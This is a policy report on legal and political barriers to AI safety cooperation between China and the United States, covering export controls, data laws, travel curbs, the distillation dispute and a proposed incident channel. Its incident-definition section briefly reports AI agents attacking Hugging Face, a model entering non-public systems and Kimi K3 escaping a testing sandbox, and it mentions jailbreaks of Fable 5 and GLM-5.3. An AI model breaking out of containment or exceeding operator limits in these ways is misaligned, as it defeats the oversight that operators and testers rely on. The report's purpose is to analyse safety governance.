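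Registration doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. An account run by China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's threshold.

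Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* expect the controls to do little harm to international exchange, because companies could still export restricted technologies by following the rules. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is letting open models out for now but making clear that it can stop them. Both views can be right, because even if officials grant licences automatically this year, they can use the same procedure to refuse them later.

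### Foreign owners and travelling staff

China's investment controls can reach AI companies that have moved abroad. After Meta bought Manus, which started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Since July 2026, China has also had its first systematic set of State Council rules on Chinese companies' investments abroad (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). These controls don't restrict test reports, but they could matter if a developer wanted to set up a testing subsidiary in Singapore or a foreign evaluator wanted shares instead of a fee.

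The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* gives the Chinese case for these controls. It argues that American investment restrictions have led some US funds to make Chinese companies leave China, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team to the United States. On this view, Beijing is responding to pressure on its companies to hand over their technology.

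News coverage of travel limits on AI staff often confuses a published regulation with a reported system of individual approvals. The regulation, State Council Order 841, is easy to verify. In force since 15 September 2026, it lets officials stop citizens leaving China if they break technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security organisation, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds, even when nobody has broken a particular export rule. But the order does not require everyone to get permission before travelling, according to 宋 and 管 (2026) in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

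The approval system is less certain because reports of it rely on anonymous sources. In May, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, adds that officials choose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. In late September, Bloomberg's sources said the limits now covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to the Ukrainian site internetua (2026).

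These reports are plausible, since the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while investigating the company's sale. But nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. If a foreign institute invites a Chinese engineer to a testing workshop abroad, the engineer may have to ask permission to go, and asking could draw attention. A video call avoids the travel problem, but the other laws still apply to what the engineer says.

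### How Beijing sees the request

Officials would also judge a request by what they fear most. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry mainly about political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answer about Taiwan, or users who become dependent on chatbots. He thinks China's shortage of computing power also affects how people there see the risk. Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI, but their progress is slower, so they believe it is still far from being able to escape human control.

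That may be changing. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July. In a May policy, three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that China was also drafting what would be the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety.

Chinese officials can worry about a risk and still distrust foreigners who want to discuss it. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". NDTV reported that other Chinese media called the warnings "fear marketing". Meanwhile, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models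 could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who had read this might see a foreign government's request for hacking logs as an attempt to gather intelligence.

China Daily objected to the American proposal partly because it left China out. It compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A request to repeat one test on one model would be much harder to attack on these grounds than a request to slow down. It would also hold the company back less, which matters because Chinese developers are trying to catch up.

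### Who has to agree

None of the laws above requires a private company to get permission before it signs a voluntary safety pledge abroad, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. In practice a company would probably check first, especially if the scheme involved a foreign government. It might have to check with several offices.

| What the company wants to do | Main authority |
|---|---|
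| Send important or personal data abroad | CAC |
| Report a software flaw | Industry ministry |
| Export weights or other listed technology | Commerce Ministry, with the science ministry |
| Send staff abroad | Immigration and police authorities, and perhaps others |
| Judge whether material concerns national security | Ministry of State Security, with the secrecy authorities |

Approval from one of these offices doesn't bind the rest. The Commerce Ministry could license model weights while the CAC objected to the user data in the accompanying logs. An official who gives approval could also take the blame for a leak and would get little credit for a useful test.

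Under a 2017 law, foreign non-profits must also register an office in mainland China or file each temporary activity with the police. For a temporary activity, they need a Chinese partner that is a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a social organisation, so a private developer doesn't qualify. If an American testing group wanted to spend a month at DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou, it would probably need a university to join the project, even if DeepSeek had agreed.

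### Computing power, customers and small teams

Limited computing power restricts cooperation less directly than one might expect. Kimi K3's ten attempts on the simulated network used at most a billion tokens in total, which would cost $3,000 at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. A developer can afford that, but it may be less willing to delay a launch for several weeks while rivals release their models, or to take engineers off the next model to answer questions about the last one.

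Chinese companies also depend on open releases to win users abroad. Much of the appeal of a downloaded model is that developers in other countries can adapt it without sending their data to China. If a safety review led a company to withhold the weights, some of those users would move to another open model. But foreign customers also give the company a reason to cooperate on safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai now offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. A cloud company could ask for test results before it lists a new model.

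Little is publicly known about how many people at Chinese developers work on severe risks. DeepSeek may have hired Concordia AI because it has few specialists of its own, but it might equally have wanted an outsider's name on the report. If a developer's team is small, answering a request for every log could take up the time of the people who should be fixing the flaw.

### One request, part by part

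Suppose a government testing institute in London examines a Chinese open-weight model with 2.5 trillion parameters and finds that a malicious file can take over a user's computer through the developer's software for loading the model. The institute reports the flaw and asks the developer for the logs of its unpublished cyber tests, to see whether the problem appeared there too.

| Part of the answer | Can the company give it? |
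|---|---|
| Confirmation of the flaw and the versions affected | Yes, and it must tell the industry ministry within two days |
| A corrected loading program | Yes |
| New public weights, if the fix needs them | After registration; later, probably under an automatic licence |
| Test settings, prompts and scores | Yes, in most cases |
| Full logs of tests with invented data | Probably, after removing sensitive parts |
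| Logs containing users' conversations | Only with a contract, certificate or security assessment, depending on the amount |
| An unreleased checkpoint | After registration; later, with a licence |
| Unfixed flaws in other companies' software | No, except to the makers of that software |
| Logs from classified work | No |

The company can quickly deal with the flaw itself. The institute already knows about it, so confirming it reveals little, and under the 2021 rules, makers are expected to fix their products and warn users.

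The logs take longer because someone has to separate invented data from real conversations, remove descriptions of flaws in other companies' software, and check for details of the training method. The company might send settings and scores in the first week and hold back everything else. If the remaining logs need a data security assessment, the CAC has 45 working days to complete it after accepting the application, and can extend this. The Commerce Ministry has 30 working days to decide on an ordinary export licence. Either review could take much longer than an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in a model that people have already downloaded.

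Even the cleaned logs carry some risk under the Counter-Espionage Law, because they show what the model can attack. A cautious company might ask the CAC for an informal opinion and send nothing until it heard back. The institute could make such a delay less likely by asking only for tests of the loading program. It could also send its own test for the company to run in China, and ask for the score and settings instead of the logs.

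If the EU's AI Office made the same request, the company would also have to consider the Data Security Law's ban on giving data to foreign enforcement bodies without approval. The ban should not apply to the London institute, which has no enforcement powers. Beijing has objected to an EU subsidy investigation. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction outside its borders when it investigated the Chinese retailer JD, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026).

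### Can foreigners get anywhere without Beijing?

Sceptics argue that engaging Chinese companies directly is pointless. If the CAC can send officials to question a company's executives and the police can stop its founders boarding a plane, the company can promise only what the government will allow. The Manus case supports this view, since moving to Singapore did not put the company beyond Beijing's reach. More controls may follow. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relays a Reuters report, based on a single source, that officials in July discussed making leaks of AI technology punishable under national security law.

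But companies have done a good deal without any public agreement between governments. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment and published its release policy, Tencent published third-party evaluations, and Z.ai answered an American survey. The companies may have cleared some of this with officials in private, but it would still be useful for a foreign institute to know that officials allowed it.

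This evidence is weaker for foreign access than for openness in general. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and tested DeepSeek's model through an interface, so no unpublished weights had to leave China. No comparable case shows a Chinese developer giving its internal logs to a foreign government.

A foreign institute can reasonably ask a company directly for test settings, scores, fixes and the reasons for a release. For users' data, unreleased weights or visits by key staff, it will probably need official consent, and it should ask the company early which office would have to give that consent.

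## What constrains foreign dealings with Chinese developers

An American institute can usually read a Chinese developer's test results without permission, but may need a licence to send the developer an unpublished test of its own. US export law controls what leaves the country and, in some cases, what can be shared with foreigners inside it. Published material is exempt, which covers a lot of ordinary safety research. The exemption helps little with the most sensitive work, because nobody should publish an unfixed vulnerability in a model's safeguards just to qualify for it.

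### What the Entity List forbids

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for exports to foreign organisations on its Entity List. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now Z.ai, and several subsidiaries to the list. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributes the listing to their role in China's military modernisation through advanced AI research.

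For these companies, the licence requirement applies to all exports covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. Malay Mail (2025) reported that officials generally refuse such licences. An unlisted Chinese company can buy most ordinary software without a licence. An American non-profit would need one to send Z.ai a private program for running shutdown tests, even if the program contained nothing dangerous.

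A company is harder to remove from the list than to add, because a committee of government agencies adds companies by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one (Federal Register, 2025). Better safety practices would therefore not get Z.ai removed if a single agency still objected to its military links.

The list doesn't forbid contact, so Americans can meet Z.ai's staff, read its papers and send it a survey, as the Future of Life Institute did. Treasury sanctions would be much stricter, because Americans generally can't pay a sanctioned company or sign contracts with it.

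BIS's Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to companies, including joint ventures, that are at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule for a year, and Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date for its return. A foreign partner should check whether BIS kept to that date before dealing with a company in which Z.ai holds a large stake. When the rule applies, even cloud hosting and remote support may need authorisation, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

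### When sharing counts as an export

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use a product. Emailing a private program to Beijing is an export. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese citizen in California can be a "deemed export" to China. The rules mostly don't cover general advice, but they bar Americans from supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence work, even if they export nothing.

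The EAR does not cover software or information that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, lists open conferences and public websites among the ways to do this. Z.ai can therefore read CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and download the British institute's open-source Inspect toolkit. A question bank that a laboratory shares only with approved partners would not count as public.

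A second exemption covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS notes that the exemption doesn't cover controlled material that someone releases in order to do the research. If researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua design a shutdown test together and plan to publish it, they can exchange their findings freely. But if an American company lends them its private test harness, the company needs to check the export rules before the Tsinghua team receives a copy.

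BIS has also written an exception that lets Americans share less sensitive technology with listed companies while developing a standard they mean to publish. Sharing a test method with Z.ai is therefore easier in an international standards committee than in a private meeting.

These exemptions don't clearly cover reports of flaws. An American who finds a prompt that makes GLM-5.3 ignore its refusal training should tell Z.ai privately, but a detailed private report might count as technology under the export rules. BIS faced a similar problem after it listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. It let researchers report security flaws in Huawei's equipment under a temporary licence, then made a narrower version of that permission permanent in 2020. It could do the same for AI companies.

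Allied institutes sometimes have more freedom. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) examined American allies' powers over AI and chip exports and identified gaps between their rules and American ones. If British law allowed it, the British institute could send Z.ai a test it had written itself. But American software remains subject to the EAR abroad, so a British test built on a private American program could still need a US licence.

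### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers agree that sending someone a closed model's weights is probably an export, but they disagree about whether letting a foreigner query the model is one too.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

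Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's position is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology was not a release. Commerce could reply that someone can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes the finished program.

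Lawfare was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". Commerce also kept its legal theory when it began to ease the order. The letter quoted by Tech Policy Press removed the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, "including deemed exports and reexports", wording that makes sense only if Commerce thought it could require a licence for access. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls.

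This dispute affects safety testing. If access is an export, an American evaluator may have to check the nationality of every tester on its staff. If an American company wanted Chinese researchers to try to break its newest model, BIS could stop the project the same day by letter, because it can impose a licence requirement on one company without consultation. A cautious company would ask the Commerce Department before giving the researchers access.

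### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

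US agencies say Chinese AI companies used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

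China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common practice, said that some American companies have distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson spent more of the statement defending distillation than denying that the six companies did it. Much of the American evidence presumably comes from the account records of companies that compete with the accused, so outsiders can't easily check the scale of the alleged distillation.

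An automated monitor meant to catch distillation could easily block a safety evaluator before it blocks a distiller. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A safety evaluation with 2,000 prompts, each run five times, needs only 10,000 exchanges, less than 0.1% of that total. But an evaluator working openly from a single account would send about 15 times as many requests as the average fraudulent account, and many would be attempts to break the safeguards.

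Sharing test logs is also a problem. A full log of an American model solving hard tasks, including its intermediate steps, is good training data for another model. After the advisory, an American developer has a strong reason to send a Chinese partner only scores and a few examples. But the partner may need the full log to work out why its own results differ.

### Limits on computing power

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. In mid-November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on this remote access, effective 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre giving a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*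 (2026).

An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 70 H100s, though running the model would take somewhat more chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to test even a model this large and stay well below the threshold. The supplier might still need a licence if the company already rented hundreds of chips from the same data centre for other work.

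The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppose an evaluator in Singapore retrains a Chinese model to remove its refusals, then gives the altered copy back to the developer. The evaluator would be wise to get legal advice, even though such retraining is a standard way to find out what someone could do with a downloaded model.

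Lawyers also question how far BIS's authority goes. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its rules have prohibited such arrangements since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises as retroactive. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

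An older BIS policy statement may worry foreign partners more. It warns that a foreign party may be added to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". An evaluator in Singapore could follow every rule and still lose access to American technology if officials misread its work.

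### Restrictions on using Chinese models

Several governments keep Chinese AI products off official devices. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from federal systems a few days later. Running downloaded weights on an isolated server, as CAISI does, avoids the app's main data risk, but a broadly worded ban still needs an exception for testers.

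The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure for private companies. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies publicly disclose when they use Chinese models, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*, citing Reuters. The measure was still only under discussion on 18 November. Disclosure might discourage companies from using the models, but it could also help safety institutes know which companies to warn if testers found a serious flaw in a model such as Alibaba's Qwen.

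The San Francisco declaration of 15 November could affect what allied institutes share. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tseng reports in The Epoch Times that the signatories will cooperate to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", without naming China. One of the five proposed working groups covers AI security and resilience. Six of the signatories, including Britain and Singapore, are founding members of the international network of testing institutes. The declaration does not ban cooperation with Chinese developers, but a British official might now check with the US government before sending a test to China.

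### Competition law

Rivals that coordinate on safety can also break competition law. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Both apply whether or not one of the companies is Chinese.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns, because the information is usually technical and does not include prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to most reports of jailbreaks and incidents. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale that scores jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Such a scale leaves each company free to decide how to respond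 to a high score.

A joint agreement to withdraw any model that scores above a certain level, or to delay new models, is harder to defend because it restricts what customers can buy. The companies could argue that the safety benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but they would not know whether a court agreed until someone sued. They can reduce the risk by letting a public institute collect the data, keeping prices and launch dates out of the meetings, and asking the Justice Department for its view beforehand.

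### Tests that teach

Even a legal exchange can be unwise, because some safety tests would help a developer build a more dangerous model. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and automatic scoring, and a good hacking test provides both. If a British team sent a developer its simulated company network, the developer could run its model through the network thousands of times and reward every successful step. The model would get better at breaking into networks, and the test would no longer measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar ones.

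Sharing tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons is risky because the questions show which steps are hard, and the reference answers may explain how to do them. Methods for getting round a model's refusals are equally useful to an attacker.

An institute can reduce these risks by sending less. It can describe the skills it tests and its statistical method without sending the tasks, or it can download the open weights, run the test itself and return a score. The drawback is that the developer then has to trust a result it can't reproduce, though seeing a few retired tasks would help.

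### What a foreign partner can exchange

The table sorts possible exchanges for an American organisation. "Advice" means the answer depends on details a lawyer or BIS would have to check. The second column covers Chinese developers that are not on the Entity List, so anyone using it should check the current list first.

| Exchange | Unlisted developer | Z.ai | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading its scores and test settings | Open | Open | Nothing leaves the United States |
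| Sending a public toolkit or test report | Open | Open | Published material is exempt |
| Writing a research paper together | Open | Open if the inputs are public | The research exemption doesn't cover controlled inputs |
| Reporting an unpublished flaw in its model | Advice | Advice, possibly a licence | The details may count as technology |
| Sending a private test harness | Advice | Licence, probably refused | Private software is subject to the EAR |
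| Giving its staff access to an unreleased American model | Advice | Advice, possibly a licence | Lawyers dispute whether access is an export |
| Supplying chips for a data centre that rents it computing power above the threshold | Licence | Licence | The November rule applies |
| Sharing a classified test of nuclear weapons knowledge | Barred | Barred | Secrecy law forbids it |
| Agreeing on prices during safety talks | Barred | Barred | Competition law forbids it |

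A briefing based on published research is a good example of an open exchange. Maxwell reports that staff from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco office in October 2026 to explain China's approach to AI safety. A private harness needs advice because one that only measures how often a model resists shutdown is much easier to approve than one containing tools for breaking into computers. The nuclear test stays barred even if both sides want to prevent the same catastrophe, because a well-designed question can reveal a secret.

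### The security case and its cost

Supporters of strict limits argue that nobody can take back a method after sharing it. Once a developer has an unpublished technique, its safety team can pass it to colleagues who build more capable models, and Chinese officials can demand it for the military. The US government believes that Zhipu's research has helped China's military and that six leading developers have taken capabilities from American models without permission. If either belief is correct, the government has good reason to doubt that these companies would use sensitive help only for safety. Requiring a licence lets licensing officials judge the risk while they can still prevent the transfer.

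A shared hacking environment or a large block of computing power could also shorten the four to nine months that defenders have before open-weight models match the best closed ones. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

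The case against the limits is that they depend too much on who receives something and too little on what it is. A harmless shutdown test sent to Z.ai faces the same licence requirement as software that could improve its models. BIS added Z.ai to the Entity List only eight months after the company signed the Seoul safety commitments. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt cooperation. A small non-profit may also drop a harmless project because it can't afford a lawyer to check whether the project is legal.

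The Anthropic order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it cut off every user, including American defenders, for more than two weeks. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that such a rule can't work for a hosted model because people can disguise their location and an American can forward the answers.

The security argument against sharing is strongest for large amounts of computing power, unpublished weights, automatically scored hacking tasks and new ways round safeguards. Any of these could directly improve a model or help an attacker, and the developer can often get the safety benefit from a score instead. The argument is weak for test settings, severity scales and warnings about a flaw in the developer's own model. When the model's weights are already public, withholding a warning protects almost nothing, because attackers can look for the flaw themselves,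 and it leaves the model's users exposed. BIS could authorise these low-risk exchanges by type, as it did for flaws in Huawei's equipment, and keep the licence requirement for everything else.

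## How governments could warn and consult each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and a dialogue on AI's risks. The channel could let officials in one country act on an incident report from the other, and the dialogue could bring the two countries' definitions and test methods closer together. As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

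### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A May 2026 newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, links that meeting to an agreement later in 2024 on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

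President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi Jinping had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard. China did not publish an agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would probably start within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

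On 20 September Bessent discussed AI and trade with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that American export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, has only one sentence on AI, which reports that the teams discussed it but gives no details.

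The summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But on 26 September both governments issued statements that mentioned the incident channel and a further exchange in November. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet. The Associated Press reported that the Chinese statement was one page long and "light on details" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

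Bessent went further on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the White House had not published its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

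Bessent described the most specific outcome when he said on television that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work.

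| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent, May | No details given |
| Which incidents the channel covers | National security incidents (Bessent, September) | AI-related incidents |
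| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent, November | Not in the public summary |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, after Shenzhen | Xi spoke of human control of AI in general |

Exchanging testing methods would do the most for interoperability, but a testing institute should treat this as an American goal until Beijing confirms that it shares the goal.

It is also unclear whether AI experts from the two governments met separately in November. Neither government had announced a date by the 17th. The Korea Times took the promised exchange to mean the Trump–Xi meeting itself, so the US government may count their meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange. Officials could also have met without telling the press.

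### What should count as an incident

Governments have had to define a reportable accident before. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities announced it only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. A convention adopted that September requires a country to report a nuclear accident if the radiation could endanger people in another country. The report must include the time, place, likely cause and protective measures. China and the United States have both joined the convention.

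An AI channel could use a similar test with three conditions: an AI system has acted outside the limits its operator set, the effects have reached systems the operator doesn't control, and the other country could suffer harm or mistake the event for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack by another.

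| Case | Outside its limits? | Effects on others' systems? | Could harm or alarm the other country? | US–China alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, since Chinese developers publish models there | Yes |
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not directly | No, but Australia needs one |
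| Kimi K3 bypasses the British institute's sandbox, August 2026 | Yes | None reported | Possibly | No, though the testers should tell Moonshot |
| Criminals use a downloaded model to attack a bank | No, people directed it | Yes | Possibly | Only if the channel also covers misuse |

The last case shows that the governments must decide whether the channel covers misuse as well as loss of control. Bessent's original concern was with non-state actors, who would mostly be misusing a model that did what they asked, and a channel limited to loss of control would miss them. But if it covers all misuse, officials could receive so many alerts about ordinary fraud that they stop reading them. Requiring a minimum level of damage, such as that from an attack on a hospital network or power grid, would keep the number of alerts manageable.

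An earlier Lawfare article on AI hotlines describes two hypothetical cases that a channel would need to handle quickly. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants Chinese forces to know that the weapon's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither government owns the system in the second case, so a rule that each side reports only on its own companies' models would not cover it.

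### From detection to response

Developers may not be the first to notice an incident. The developer of a hosted model can see its agents' logs, but the victim of a break-in may detect it first. If an open-weight model is running on someone else's computers, the developer may have no logs. Governments therefore need reports from victims, cloud companies and testing institutes as well as from developers.

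Each government also needs someone to send and receive alerts. Bessent and He are trade negotiators with many other responsibilities, so they are poorly placed to take a call in the middle of the night. A permanent duty desk would be more reliable, and each country could choose which agency runs it. The nuclear convention has a useful rule that every member must name a contact point that other countries can reach at any time.

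Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But such talks are fragile. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

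Separating the alert desk from the dialogue would reduce this risk, because a government could leave the talks without shutting down the alert line. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which draws on work at the think tank IAPS, favours a light but formal arrangement for notifying incidents and sharing information, and considers it relatively achievable. Each government's alert desk could also send the other a weekly test message, which would quickly show if one side had stopped answering.

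The first alert should be short, because investigators will know little at that point and lawyers will delay a long one. It should give the time, the type of system, the known effects, whether the operator has contained the incident, and how confident the sender is. A fuller report can follow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For example, the receiver could use network addresses or the checksum of a malicious file without learning how the sender's model works.

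The receiver then has to decide whether to believe the alert, because a government could describe a deliberate attack as an AI accident to avoid retaliation. The receiver can search its own networks for the addresses in the alert, which would help confirm what happened but not why. It can also try to reproduce the behaviour if the model is open-weight. If the model is hosted, the evidence about the cause is in the developer's logs, so the receiver would have to rely on the sender or on independent investigators.

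If the alert looks genuine, the receiver should acknowledge it, warn the organisations at risk and report back what those organisations find. The governments would also need to agree on what the receiver may not do, such as publishing details of a flaw before companies have fixed it. An American sender has a particular reason to leave unfixed flaws out of a first alert, because it cannot control which Chinese agencies would see them.

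### What governments learn from their own companies

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that governments' lack of information to share is a more urgent problem than the channel itself, because American and Chinese AI companies don't currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

In the United States, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord sets no deadline for telling a regulator about safety problems. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive incident reports, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make reporting compulsory. Democrats won both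 chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA. They could revive the bills, though Trump could still veto them.

The federal government also has few people to check what it receives. CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while the British institute has almost $90 million, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

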